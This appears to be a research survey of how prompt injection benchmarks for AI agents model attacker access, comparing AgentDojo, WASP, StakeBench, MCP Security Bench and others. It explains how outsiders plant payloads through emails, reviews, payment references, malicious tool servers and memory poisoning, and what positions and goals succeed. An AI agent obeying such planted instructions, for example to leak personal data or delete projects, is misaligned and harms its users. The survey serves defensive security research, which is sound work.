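To list a product on a marketplace, an attacker has to become a seller. The platform may ask for identity documents and a bank account, and it can remove the listing or close the shop. The seller controls text that a shopping agent is likely to read when it compares products. A reviewer controls less text, and on sites that accept reviews only from buyers, has to buy each product before reviewing it. Benchmarks that model buyers and vendors, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues, assume that the attacker is already a buyer or vendor.

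A payment reference is the short message a payer attaches to a bank transfer. To write one, an attacker needs the recipient's account details and has to send money. An agent that checks incoming payments or explains a bank statement will then read the text as part of the transaction record.

The amount transferred can be tiny. If a bank allows free one-cent transfers, the 830 tries in the earlier invented example would cost $8.30. The risk of being identified is a bigger deterrent, because the payer's bank has normally checked who owns the account and the recipient usually sees a name beside the reference. An attacker who wants to stay anonymous has to use someone else's account.

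### What each prerequisite costs

The table lists the prerequisites roughly from easiest to hardest to meet. The order is a judgement, because platforms don't publish what it takes to get admitted.

| Prerequisite | What the attacker spends | Exposure of identity |
|---|---|---|
| Free account | Minutes | Low: an email address, perhaps a phone number |
| Account with some age or a few edits | Days of waiting and a little work | Low |
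| Bank transfer | A cent or more, plus any fee | High: the bank knows the payer, and the recipient usually sees a name |
| Purchase before a review | The price of the product | Medium to high: payment and delivery details |
| Accepted chat request | An account at an organisation and a plausible reason to write | Medium: the recipient sees a name, which may be false |
| Accepted code contribution | Hours or more of useful work | Low: often only a username |
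| Seller account | Fees, paperwork and something to sell | High: identity and bank documents |
| Guest account or shared channel | A working relationship, often with an administrator's approval | High: the company knows the person or their employer |
| Full membership | Usually a job | High: the employer has checked who they are |

A method that takes less money or effort can carry a higher risk of identification. A one-cent transfer can lead investigators straight to the sender, while someone who spends a weekend fixing bugs in a code project may remain anonymous. An attacker who fears prosecution may therefore prefer the code project. Using a stolen card or bank account reduces the risk of a transfer, but the attacker has to obtain one first.

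Platform rules specify who may write, but not how hard it is to become one of those people. Slack requires an owner or administrator to invite a guest, but that person might spend a month checking a contractor or approve every request in a minute. For direct messages, the difficulty depends on how often employees accept requests from strangers, a number the rules don't provide. An attacker who wrote to ten employees, each deciding independently, would have a 65% chance of at least one acceptance if one in ten employees accepted such requests, and about a 10% chance if one in a hundred did.

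### Compromised contacts and forwarded messages

An attacker can avoid these requirements by taking over an account that already meets them. Someone who steals a supplier employee's password can post in the shared channel, edit the shared files and send documents from a trusted domain. Google therefore advises companies to make sure that every domain on their list of trusted partners uses two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) or similar protection.

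Stealing an account may be difficult, but recipients then see the account owner's name instead of the attacker's. It can also make the sender harder to block. Passaic Public Schools' *Google Drive shared document phishing spam*, a guide for school staff, notes that users of organisational accounts can't block people in their own domain or a trusted partner's domain on Drive, so an administrator has to intervene.

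An attacker can get text into a private channel without stealing an account if a member forwards it. Suppose a stranger sends a complaint to a company's sales address, and a salesperson pastes it into an internal channel to ask for help. The stranger can't post in that channel, but an agent that reads it will now see the stranger's words under an employee's name. The attacker can't count on this, since the salesperson may ignore or summarise the complaint, but the attempt only requires sending an email.

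Companies have good reasons to trust internal senders more than strangers. They know who their employees are, can discipline them, and have authorized them to make certain requests. An agent that treated every colleague as a stranger would be of little use. But those reasons don't apply to a thief using an employee's account, or to text that an employee merely passes on. A system that bases its trust in a message only on the latest sender will treat an outsider's complaint as internal once an employee forwards it.

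Chang and colleagues point out that restrictions on untrusted sources aren't enough in cases like these, and a detector still has to check the content itself.

An agent can also forward an attacker's text. Chang and colleagues discuss an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which an untrusted document plants a rule in the assistant's long-term memory. The rule may return to the context as trusted guidance in a later session, even though the attacker never had permission to write to that memory.

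## What benchmarks let the attacker write

Prompt injection benchmarks don't account for who would be able to place the payload. Their designers simulate a mailbox or a bank account and mark positions in the data, called injection slots, where the experimenter puts the payload. When the agent calls a tool, the payload comes back in the tool's return value, which is everything the tool gives the agent. In real life, a stranger could fill some of these slots, while others would take a colleague or the owner of a website, but the published success rate usually averages over all of them. *MetaPI* (2026) criticises the usual definition of indirect injection for not specifying where an attacker can plausibly place a payload and which aims are reasonable from there.

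### How the payload gets into a tool's result

InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark by Zhan, Liang and colleagues, puts the attacker's text in front of the model most directly. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as feeding the model a single piece of adversarial data as a tool's output. The model doesn't have to decide which tool to call, so it can't miss the payload. The test is much the same whether the data is a product review, which a real attacker could post by meeting the shop's requirements for reviewers, or an internal memo, which would require a job at the company.

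AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, leaves more steps to the agent. It simulates four environments and gives the agent 97 user tasks, such as summarising a day's appointments. The designers put placeholders in each environment's data and recorded, for every user task, a sequence of tool calls that solves it. To set up an attack, the software finds the placeholders in the outputs of those calls and fills each with text that the attack supplies. The agent then starts the task and reads the payload in the outputs of the tools it calls.

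So the first three conditions (writing, acceptance and survival) hold by design. Retrieval nearly always holds too, because the designers used the recorded tool calls to put payloads in places that the model queries. An agent that gives up early or takes an unusual route could still miss the payload.

The example attack in the AgentDojo paper fills every placeholder that the lookup returns. If a task requires two tools and both outputs contain placeholders, the payload appears in both. A real attacker would then need write access to both sources, which might mean sending an email and editing a shared file.

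### AgentDojo's four suites

AgentDojo calls each environment and its tasks a suite. The paper doesn't list the slots one by one, but it and later papers describe slots in emails, calendar events, files, a bill and web pages. Who could fill them varies a lot, even within a suite.

#### Workspace

The user in this suite has an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. The inbox is the easiest of these for a stranger to place text in.

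It is less clear whether a stranger could place the payload in a calendar. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* shows a case in which the user asks who else is coming to a networking event on 26 May, and the payload is in the entry for that event. Only the organiser and guests with permission to change the event can edit it, so the attacker would have to be a member or business contact. But one of AgentDojo's tools returns all the appointments for a given day. If an agent used that tool, the results would also include a stranger's invitation for 26 May, provided the calendar accepts invitations from strangers.

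Files raise the same difficulty if the task names an existing one, which a stranger can't edit.

#### Banking

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) describes the banking suite as having 11 tools, 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, covering work such as handling transactions and summarising statements.

In one task, the user asks the assistant to pay a bill stored as a text file. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the payload replaced the information the agent needed to pay the bill. The company that issued the bill could have written such a file, so the attacker would be a business contact. Anyone else would have to change a file the user already has, which requires access an outsider lacks.

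A company can ask for money by sending a bill that names the amount and the account to pay into. It would need an injection only to get something a biller has no right to, such as the customer's other transactions. *MetaPI* generalizes this distinction by separating participants, whose content the task relies on, from bystanders, whose content the agent meets only incidentally. A participant's request counts as an attack only if it exceeds that person's authority, whereas any malicious aim counts if it comes from a bystander. Job applicants may describe themselves in a résumé, for example, but they can't certify that the personnel department has approved the hire.

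Whether the attacker is a participant in the task or a bystander affects their access as well as their aims. A participant has to be the biller or the applicant, but the agent must read their content to finish the task. A bystander may only need to send an email, though the agent may never open it.

A banking assistant also reads incoming payments. In *Securing a European Bank's Financial AI Assistant*, the security company Blue41 describes its own finding that an attacker can put text in a victim's transaction history by sending a tiny transfer.

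#### Travel

The travel suite covers hotels, restaurants and car rentals. A hotel usually writes its own listing, which makes it a content owner. A reviewer needs an account, and on some sites a completed booking.

A hotel owner and a reviewer would want different things from an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues mention a hotel whose listing contains a payload that makes the agent always choose it. The suite's hardest attack instead asks the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. It never worked on GPT-4o, the model they studied most closely, often because the agent carried out only one of the two actions. A reviewer would gain little from the booking but might well want the personal information.

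#### Slack

In the Slack suite, Debenedetti and colleagues place the payloads in web pages that the agent visits while it posts to channels and messages the user's colleagues. The natural attacker is the website's owner, who doesn't need the invitation that outsiders usually need to write in a company's chat. The user or a colleague still has to send the agent to that page.

Attacks on this suite succeeded 92% of the time against GPT-4o, compared with 47.7% across all four suites. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest the rate is so high because the attacker controls a large share of the tools' output. The 92% is a poor guide to the risk from outsiders who post in chat, because a guest in a busy channel adds only one message among many, while the owner of a page can fill all of it.

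The table assigns each kind of text to an attacker position. It includes payment references, listings, reviews and chat messages because agents in these settings read them, whether or not AgentDojo has a place for injected text in each.

| Suite | Text the agent reads | Who could write it | Attacker position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Email | Anyone with the address | Stranger |
| Workspace | Event the user asks about | Organiser, or a guest who may edit it | Member or business contact |
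| Workspace | Existing file | Anyone with editing permission | Member or business contact |
| Banking | Bill | The company that issued it | Business contact |
| Banking | Payment reference | Anyone with a bank account and the victim's details | Closest to a free-account holder, but identifiable |
| Travel | Hotel listing | The hotel | Content owner |
| Travel | Review | A registered user, sometimes only a customer | Free-account holder or business contact |
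| Slack | Web page | The site's owner | Content owner |
| Slack | Channel message | A member, guest or connected organisation | Member or business contact |

An average over the whole benchmark also depends on how many cases each suite contains. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 pairs of user task and injection task in version 1.2.1 of AgentDojo: 560 in workspace, 144 in banking, 140 in travel and 105 in Slack. Workspace therefore makes up 59% of the average and Slack 11%. These shares reflect how many tasks the designers wrote, not how often attackers can reach each surface.

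### Agent Security Bench and MCP Security Bench

According to *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the attacker in Agent Security Bench (ASB) can intercept the user's queries and insert instructions directly into the agent. A free account or a shared document wouldn't give an attacker that access. It would take a compromised machine or control of the agent's own software, and someone who had either would no longer be an outsider. ASB covers four categories of attack, so this objection may not apply to all its results.

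In MCP Security Bench, Zhang, Li and colleagues replace that power with control of a tool server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets agents discover and call tools on other people's servers. The attacker can publish the server through an outside directory, and writes the tool's name, description and parameters as well as its responses. The agent's software copies names and descriptions into the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, so the attacker's text can reach the context before the agent calls any tool.

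The benchmark contains about 2,000 attack cases with 405 tools, and the highest reported success rate is 75.83%. Putting a server online takes only modest technical skill. Getting a user or administrator to connect an agent to it may be much harder, but in the benchmark the agent is already connected. Some attacks then try to get the agent to choose a malicious tool over a legitimate one, for instance by giving the malicious tool a similar name.

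One type of attack in the benchmark, which Zhang, Li and colleagues call retrieval injection, needs no hostile server. A legitimate tool fetches data that the attacker has altered. The author of a web page could carry out this attack. An overall success rate for the benchmark would therefore combine attacks by people who operate malicious software with attacks by people who only publish text.

### Three meanings of control over tool output

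*CounterSteer* (2026) gives the adversary control over content that reaches the model through tool results, and calls this the standard setting of AgentDojo and of the email contest that Abdelnabi and colleagues ran. But contestants wrote a single email, while AgentDojo's attacker can replace a bill. *AgentSecBench* uses a similarly broad phrase, "write or influence". Such wording could mean that the attacker writes one field of a tool's return value, inserts text anywhere in that value, replaces it entirely, or provides the tool itself.

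#### Writing one field

If an assistant fetches the ten newest emails, a stranger who sent one of them controls that email's subject and body. Other people wrote the text before and after it, and the mail tool sets the order.

The sender can influence the order a little, since a later email may appear nearer one end of the list if the tool sorts by date. Debenedetti and colleagues note that attackers may sometimes have such influence, though AgentDojo doesn't simulate it. The sender still can't make anyone run the search, and Zhang and colleagues place the same limit on their attackers.

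#### Choosing the position or replacing the content

An attacker would need to control the mailbox, or the software that reads it, to put text after the last of the ten emails or to delete a colleague's message. To make the same change on a web page, the attacker needs only to own the page, because the whole result belongs to one person. The assumption is therefore mild for an agent that opens a single page but extreme for one that reads messages from different people.

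A payload's position in a tool's result can make a large difference to whether the attack succeeds. In the AgentDojo experiments, payloads near the end worked best, with average success of up to 70% against GPT-4o. An experimenter who always puts the payload last may therefore get a higher success rate than an attacker whose text lands in the middle can achieve.

#### Providing the tool

The operator of the mail tool can rewrite all ten emails, invent an error message, or return text that nobody sent. An attacker who publishes an MCP server and persuades someone to connect it can do the same with that server's results. A company that runs a legitimate service could also turn hostile, or an attacker could take over its servers.

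*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* uses "provider" for a weaker attacker, someone who offers a product or service that the agent might recommend. The provider can write only content associated with that offer and can't change the public facts about any product, see the user's private information, or alter the agent's tools and permissions. A seller with an ordinary marketplace account has roughly this access, so among the five positions used here, the provider is closer to a content owner than to a tool operator.

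The experiment measured how much such a seller could influence users' choices. GPT-5 acted as the assistant, and six language models took turns as the simulated user. Each user chose among three products, and the experimenters compared neutral text about the seller's product with text designed to steer the assistant. They ran 144 combinations of task, user profile and difficulty in each of three simulated environments. The steering text raised the share of users who chose the seller's product by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three environments.

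The seller didn't need to know anything about the user, because the text gave general directions and the assistant looked up the user's needs itself and used them to argue for the product. All the users were simulated, and the product never clearly conflicted with their main requirements, so the results don't show that real buyers would be as easy to persuade. But the seller's access is realistic, since shops routinely let sellers describe what they sell.

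### Threat models in 2026

A threat model sets out what the attacker knows and can do. The threat models published this year differ mainly in how freely the attacker may change what the agent reads.

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training models to resist injections. The adversary controls the output of one or more tools and inserts text at a chosen position inside an observation, the paper's term for what a tool returns. In the paper's tests on AgentDojo, the benchmark's placeholders presumably fix the position, so the adversary's choice of position matters mostly in the training data. The model being trained writes the attacks for that data and decides where to put them without seeing the user's request.

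*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows much less. The attacker may add instructions at a designated place, but may not edit, delete, replace or reorder anything already there. The attacker still needs a way to write there. In the opening example, a user asks for a workshop announcement based on planning notes, and the attacker appends an instruction to the notes. A stranger would normally need permission to edit or comment on the notes, or would have to get a participant to paste the text in.

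*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for command-line agents, lets the attacker append, prepend, insert or replace text. Its examples include a public repository's README (the project's introductory page), a comment in a Stack Overflow code snippet, and a third-party service's error message. Anyone can write a README for their own repository, but changing someone else's requires a maintainer's approval, and only the service's operator normally controls its error messages.

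In *Where You Inject Matters* (2026), the attacker can modify a surface that the agent may read, and a learning program searches for both the best place to put the text and the best wording. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) instead treats the attacker as a content publisher, and the test scenario determines the surface.

| Work | What the attacker may change | Closest real attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Adds text at one designated place | Someone who may comment on or add to that document |
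| *Agent Hacks Agents* | Edits one surface, which the scenario fixes | The publisher of that content |
| *Where You Inject Matters* | Modifies a surface and chooses the place | An owner or editor of that surface |
| *INFUSE* | Appends, prepends, inserts or replaces | The content's owner, or a provider for error messages |
| Dhouib and colleagues | Inserts text anywhere in a tool's result | The page's owner, or the tool's provider |

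#### What the attacker knows

Some of these attackers also have more information than an outsider would. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that uses a language model to write attacks, and it gives that model the harmless documents around the slot, which for a banking assistant might be the victim's own records. Gong and colleagues give their attack generator the user's request and an example of a correct outcome. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* assumes the attacker has full knowledge of how the agent works, including its prompt templates and tools.

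This extra knowledge may matter less than the extra access. In that last study, attacks designed for many tasks did at least as well as attacks tailored to one known task. In the AgentDojo experiments, giving the correct names of both the user and the model raised the success rate only from 45.8% to 47.7%, while using a wrong name for either roughly halved it. An attacker who isn't sure of the names would therefore do better to leave them out.

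### Is this too much access?

An attacker who controls a whole page may not need an injection. For example, someone who controls the payment form in an online shop can collect the card numbers that people and agents type in. On sites run by other people, the attacker can't do what the experiment assumes. A forum user can usually post a comment, but can't cover the page with a pop-up or rewrite other users' posts.

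Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, similarly criticise work that lets attackers modify the environment arbitrarily. They accept that this helps to validate defences, but argue that it overstates what attackers can do and can't accurately reflect real-world performance. They let their own attacker write only in places where a real one could.

Their method doesn't fully follow this rule. To train their agents, they insert payloads at random positions in tool results. They then test the agents on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, where attack success on AgentDojo falls from 7.59% to 1.26% for one model and from 16.97% to 1.05% for another. The random positions are easy to justify, since they keep the model from learning to expect attacks in one place. But the test results depend on AgentDojo's slots, including those that an outsider couldn't fill.

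Researchers who prefer to assume a strong attacker can reply that hostile providers exist, that defences shouldn't depend on today's platform settings, and that testing against a strong attacker gives an upper bound on the risk.

#### Hostile providers

Anyone can publish an MCP server, so it makes sense to test agents against malicious ones. Injection can also give an attacker access that running a server or website doesn't, which partly answers the objection about the payment form. A malicious weather service can return a false forecast without injection, but it can't read the user's email. If the agent also has a mail tool, an injection might get it to send that email to the attacker. Likewise, the owner of an online shop can reach a customer's calendar only through the customer's agent.

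So the objection holds only where the attacker already controls everything the attack is meant to reach through the agent. But the existence of hostile providers doesn't justify assuming that someone who sends an email has a provider's powers. A company that uses only its own tools and one large mail service may reasonably care much more about email senders than about hostile providers.

#### Changing platform settings

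Platform rules do change. Google gave administrators new control over calendar invitations only this August, and a company can open a private channel to a supplier at any time. A model developer sells to customers with many different settings and can't count on any particular one, so it is sensible for the developer to test a wide range of positions.

Some limits on the attacker hold under any ordinary configuration. For example, the sender of an email can't rewrite the other messages in the inbox. A company that deploys one agent also knows its own rules and can test against them.

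Training against strong attackers might also make agents less useful, because a model that learns to distrust tool results may ignore legitimate guidance in them. In an example from Dhouib and colleagues, an undefended model fetched a verification code through its tools and completed a password change. A defended model stopped at that step and asked the user for the code, although its instructions were to finish the whole task. But their method, which trains against an adversary who can write anywhere in a tool result, reduced one model's (Gemma's) ordinary performance on AgentDojo by only one percentage point. A rival method, SecAlign++, reduced it by seven points for the same resistance. This suggests that much of the loss comes from the training method rather than the strength of the assumed attacker.

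#### Upper bounds

Let F be the set of texts and positions open to a real outsider, G the set that the benchmark allows, and s(x) the success rate of attack x. If G contains all of F, then

max s(x) over G ≥ max s(x) over F

because the stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one. This is correct, but a benchmark has to find the best attack in G for its result to be the bound. Most run a fixed set of attacks instead. The real maximum may be much higher, as CAISI found with newly written attacks.

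An attack's success also depends on its goal. Gong and colleagues compared ordinary attacks, which aim at a fixed and often unrelated outcome, with attacks that leave most of a correct answer intact but make it wrong or harmful. On language tasks, ordinary attacks succeeded within three tries in 3.2% of cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection. Attacks aimed at a wrong answer succeeded in 36.7% of cases, and those aimed at a harmful one in 18.4%. In all of these tests, the attacker could only add text. A low attack success rate in a test that gives the attacker wide access but one crude goal could therefore underestimate the risk from an attacker with less access and a better goal.

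#### Rankings of models and defences

Even a correct upper bound on attack success can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model X obeys 20% of payloads at the end of a tool's result but only 2% of those in the middle, while model Y obeys 8% in either place. X looks worse in a benchmark that lets the attacker choose the position, but it is safer than Y against a real attacker who can write only in the middle, where it obeys 2% of payloads and Y obeys 8%.

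If the position of the attacker's text affected every model equally, the ranking of models would not depend on it. AgentDojo's position results cover only GPT-4o, so they can't show whether the effect is equal across models. Gong and colleagues found that models ranked differently under attacks aimed at wrong answers than under attacks aimed at harmful ones. Those attacks differ in the attacker's goal rather than access, but the result shows that rankings can depend on how a benchmark defines the attack.

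A benchmark can also underrate filters that clean up tool results, at least on how well the agent serves its user, when the payload overwrites something the user needs. A filter might remove every trace of an attack from the bill in AgentDojo's banking suite, but if the payload has replaced the amount and the account number, the agent still can't pay, and the benchmark counts the user's task as a failure. If the attacker had only been able to add text, the same filter would have left a usable bill.

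A benchmark can also make a defence look better than it is. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that many defences do well on existing benchmarks by suppressing what the agent reads from its surroundings, but fail on tasks where the agent legitimately has to act on what it finds, such as following a configuration file. An agent that ignores every instruction in a tool's result will resist even an attacker who can write anywhere, so a test against that attacker favours it unless the tasks also require the agent to follow such instructions.

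Large differences between defences are more likely than small ones to hold when the attacker's access changes, particularly if a defence works the same way wherever the payload sits. In the AgentDojo experiments, one defence had the agent choose its tools before it read any outside text, and attack success fell to 7.5%. Another repeated the user's request after each tool call, and attacks still succeeded 27.8% of the time. Limiting the attacker to a single field probably wouldn't reverse that order, because an agent that has given up its mail-sending tool can't send an email no matter where the payload is. To rank defences that are only a few points apart, researchers would have to run the same tests twice, once with the payload anywhere and once only in fields that an outsider can fill.

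## Benchmarks that restrict the attacker to writable fields

Some benchmark designers put the payload only where an ordinary user of the website could write. Their results come closer to what an outsider could achieve. Most of these tests still bring the agent to the page containing the payload, and some give the attacker knowledge that an outsider wouldn't have.

### WASP

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests web agents on a working copy of GitLab, which hosts code, and a working forum modelled on Reddit. The attacker can open issues and comment on GitLab, and can post and comment on the forum. The attacker can't change a page's layout, add a pop-up, edit other people's comments or inspect the agent's internals. A real attacker could get the same access to a public project or an open forum with a free account.

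The benchmark gives the attacker 21 goals, such as deleting the user's code project, becoming an owner of it, or changing the email address on the user's forum account. Evtimov and colleagues checked that each goal was possible on the simulated site. In every test, the agent has an easy task to do on the page that contains the payload, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue, and it opens that page, so it always retrieves the payload.

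They measured how often the agent began to follow the payload and how often it achieved the attacker's aim.

| Model | Began to follow the payload | Achieved the attacker's aim |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v2) | 51.2% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.3% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.6% | 1.2% |

Across the agents tested, the rates for partial success ranged from 16% to 86%, and the rates for completed attacks ranged from 0% to 17%. The percentages in the table are all consistent with 84 cases per model. If that is the number used, GPT-4o completed one attack and o1 completed 14 of the 72 it began.

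Evtimov and colleagues attribute this gap to the agents' limited abilities. To make the attacker an owner of a project, an agent has to leave the issue, find the right settings page and fill in a form, and these agents seldom managed all of these steps. The low completion rate therefore isn't evidence that restricting the attacker to posts and comments makes agents safe. All five models are also old now, and a newer model that navigates websites better could complete more of these attacks, unless its developer has also trained it not to begin them.

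The attacker's knowledge is less realistic than the attacker's access. In one version of the attack, the payload refers to the user's exact task, which a stranger would have to guess. The payload in another version doesn't mention the task.

Placing a payload in a field that ordinary users can write to doesn't show that the site would accept it from one of them. An experimenter who runs a copy of a website can write a post straight into its database or publish it from an administrator's account. Either method skips any length checks, posting limits and restrictions on new users that an outsider would face. To test whether the site accepts the payload, as well as whether the agent obeys it, the experimenter would have to submit it through the normal form from a new account, with the site's usual protections switched on.

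### Tasks that don't require the attacker's text

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) divides web tasks by whether the agent has to read text that the site's owner can't vouch for. Sorting products by name doesn't require reading such text, but evaluating a product's reviews does.

By that test, WASP's thumbs-up task doesn't require the attacker's text. The agent needs to find the button, and nothing in the issue changes what it should do. Another WASP task asks the agent to comment on a forum post, saying that the user had a similar experience, so the user has already supplied what to write. The agent sees the payload only because it observes the whole page.

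This makes such tasks easy for a defence that hides untrusted text. Nikolić and colleagues propose one that replaces reviews, comments and similar regions with labelled placeholders. If the agent needs a fact from one of these regions, it asks a separate, isolated model, which can reply only with a restricted type of answer, such as a number, a date, or yes or no. Strengthened versions of the WASP attacks never succeeded against this defence.

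That zero is good evidence that the defence stops planted instructions from reaching the agent. But the defence also hides the issue's text, which an agent doesn't need to add a thumbs-up but might need badly to sort through bug reports. Nikolić and colleagues therefore built ten websites with ten tasks each, half of which require untrusted text. In both halves, agents completed about as many tasks with the defence as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On a GitLab test suite, the agents recovered their full performance only when the isolated model could also return free text, which the user had to approve first.

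In the same work, Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to mark every untrusted region on GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit, which gives some idea of how many places on a site are open to outside text. Their definition also covers material that the owner imports from elsewhere, so not every marked region is open to a stranger. With so few rules needed, a benchmark designer could plausibly list the open regions by hand.

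Identifying writable fields automatically may be harder. Nikolić and colleagues report that a language model's labels agreed closely with human ones. But Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, found that the same method missed 44.1% of untrusted free text when run with Qwen3.8-27B. A designer who relied on labels like these to find writable fields would miss many.

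### StakeBench

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces StakeBench, which applies the same restriction to online shopping. Attackers can write product reviews, set the reviews' ratings, and provide the seller's information about a product. They can't alter the shop's software, the agent or the browser. The researchers combined 13 attack templates with 12 product categories and ran each of the 156 resulting cases three times on each of four agents.

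| Browser agent | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | GPT-5 | 41.67% |
| NanoBrowser | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.59% |
| BrowserUse | GPT-5 | 52.99% |
| BrowserUse | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.85% |

These rates are far above WASP's rates for completed attacks, although both benchmarks confine the attacker to fields that ordinary users can write to. StakeBench tested newer models, and its attacks have different goals. A WASP attacker typically tries to make the agent do something unrelated to its task, whereas in some StakeBench attacks the attacker tries to make a shopping agent buy a different product, which is close to what it was already doing.

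One StakeBench experiment suggests that an attack is much more likely to succeed when its aim is close to the user's task. Wang and colleagues varied the aim of one attack but kept the attacker's access the same. When the attacker wanted the agent to buy a different product of the kind the user had requested, the attack succeeded 70.83% of the time on BrowserUse and 79.17% on NanoBrowser. When the product came from a different category, success fell to about 30% on both. When the aim wasn't a purchase, it was 5.56% on BrowserUse and 27.78% on NanoBrowser. A seller trying to divert a sale from a direct competitor therefore has a much better chance than someone using the same review for an unrelated purpose.

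The overall rates also combine attacks by reviewers with attacks by sellers, who usually face stricter identity checks. A marketplace that checks its sellers carefully but lets anyone post a review would want separate rates for each. Wang and colleagues break the results down by victim rather than by attacker. Attacks on users succeeded about 50% of the time, and attacks on sellers succeeded 57% to 60% of the time.

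#### Reaching the payload

StakeBench also measured how much less often an attack succeeds when the agent has to find the payload itself. On BrowserUse, the researchers ran variants of the unwanted-purchase attack from several starting points. The attack succeeded in 97.2% of runs that started at the payload and 70.8% of runs that started at the shop's homepage. Based on the agent's logs, the difference appears to come from runs that went wrong before the agent reached the payload. If agents that reached the payload obeyed it at the same 97.2% rate in both conditions, about 73% of the runs from the homepage reached it.

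The payload and the attacker's access stay the same in this comparison, so it comes close to isolating the effect of retrieval. But the user's task led to the attacked product, so the 73% is the chance that a somewhat unreliable agent reaches the payload when its task leads there. A stranger's review on a product nobody asks about would succeed much less often. Wang and colleagues point out that better agents would get lost less often, which would raise the success rate even if they were no more likely to obey the payload.

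### Site owners and site users

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks on web agents by whether the attacker owns the site or uses it. An owner can change anything on the page, and the paper counts someone who has broken into the site as an owner. A malicious user can upload a product image or write a post. The benchmark tests detectors, so its results show whether malicious content gets past them, not whether an agent would obey it.

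The table shows the share of each attack's malicious text that the best single text detector caught. It gives two results where the researchers tested samples both with and without an explicit instruction.

| Attack | Attacker's position | What the attacker changes | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASP | User | Posts, issues and comments | 61% |
| VWA-Adv | User | Product image, which alters the caption the agent reads | 40% with an instruction, 8% without |
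| EIA | Owner | Hidden elements in the page | 100% with an instruction, 0% without |
| Pop-up | Owner | Pop-ups | 1% |
| VPI, emails and messages | Disputed | Emails and messages | 55% |
| VPI, web text | Disputed | Pop-ups | 96% |

Owners wrote both the easiest and the hardest texts to catch, so a detector's success here depends much more on how the attack works than on the attacker's access. One detector that looks at a picture of the page, based on GPT-4o, caught 93% of the WASP pages and 75% of the pop-ups, nearly all of which text detectors had missed.

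The position for VPI is "disputed" because Liu and colleagues list its attacker as a malicious user in one place and describe a website owner in another. Each description fits part of the attack. A stranger can send an email but can't add a pop-up to someone else's page, so a single label for the whole attack would be wrong for one of these.

The success rates in the original papers don't show how much an attacker gains by owning the site. The highest was 67% for VWA-Adv, which needs only a user's access, and 99.9% for WebInject, in which the site's owner alters the page's pixels. But the WebInject attacker also has the agent's model and can tune the attack against it, and the two attacks have different aims, so the 33-point difference can't all be due to access.

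Detectors also raise false alarms on more pages when a site lets many people write. Liu and colleagues' combination of all their text detectors wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless comments and issues. Their pages held 6.7 of these on average, so if the errors are independent, about 15.5% of harmless pages would contain at least one false alarm. An agent that stopped at every flagged page would abandon all of these, which might lead its operator to loosen the detector.

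### What changes when access changes

An agent sees the text an attacker places, not the permissions that allowed it. Extra access can therefore help an attacker by letting them write more text, put it in a better position, remove other people's words or write in another field. Most published comparisons change more than the attacker's access. Isolating the effect of access would require changing only which edits are allowed, while keeping the model, the user's task, the attacker's aim and the effort put into the attack the same.

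In one StakeBench condition, the attacker has stronger access and puts the payload directly into the user's request. Success rates ranged from 76.85% to 92.28%, higher than any result for reviews and listings. But this condition also uses nine different attack templates, and the payload replaces the user's instruction instead of competing with it. The increase reflects all of these differences together, so a shop can't use it to estimate how much risk it would avoid by restricting who can post reviews.

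#### Adding text or replacing everything

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two levels of attacker control over the carrier, the paper's word for the email, page or file that holds the payload. Under limited control, the payload sits inside otherwise legitimate content, such as text added to a real webpage. Under full control, it fills the whole carrier, as when the attacker replaces an entire site.

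The limited-control setting covered 181 tasks, 12 models and three styles of payload. On average, 9% of runs ended in an unsafe outcome. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at or below 1.1% with every style, while GLM-4.7-Flash ranged from 20.4% to 37.0%. Changing only the style could change the rate a lot. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate was 7.2% with one style and 39.2% with another. So researchers comparing two kinds of access could easily mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the access, unless they use the same payloads in both.

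Replacing the whole carrier also removes the information the agent needs for the user's task, as overwriting the bill did in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues therefore leave task completion out of the overall score in this setting, so the overall scores for the two settings measure different things. Even the rates of unsafe outcomes may differ for a reason other than how much text the attacker controls. An agent with nothing else to work on might follow the payload because it is the only guidance available, or might stop and report that the document is missing.

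An owner with full control could also keep the legitimate text and add the payload to it. A page containing only the payload therefore tests just one way of using full control, which may not be an effective one.

For some carriers, such as email, full control is easier to get than limited control. A stranger can write a whole email but can't add a sentence to a colleague's. In one of AgentCanary's examples, the user asks for a summary of the email about the holidays, and the payload sits inside an announcement addressed to colleagues. An outsider would have to send a new email that looked like the announcement and hope the agent picked it. On someone else's website, limited control is easier to get, because anyone may be able to add a comment but only the owner can replace the page.

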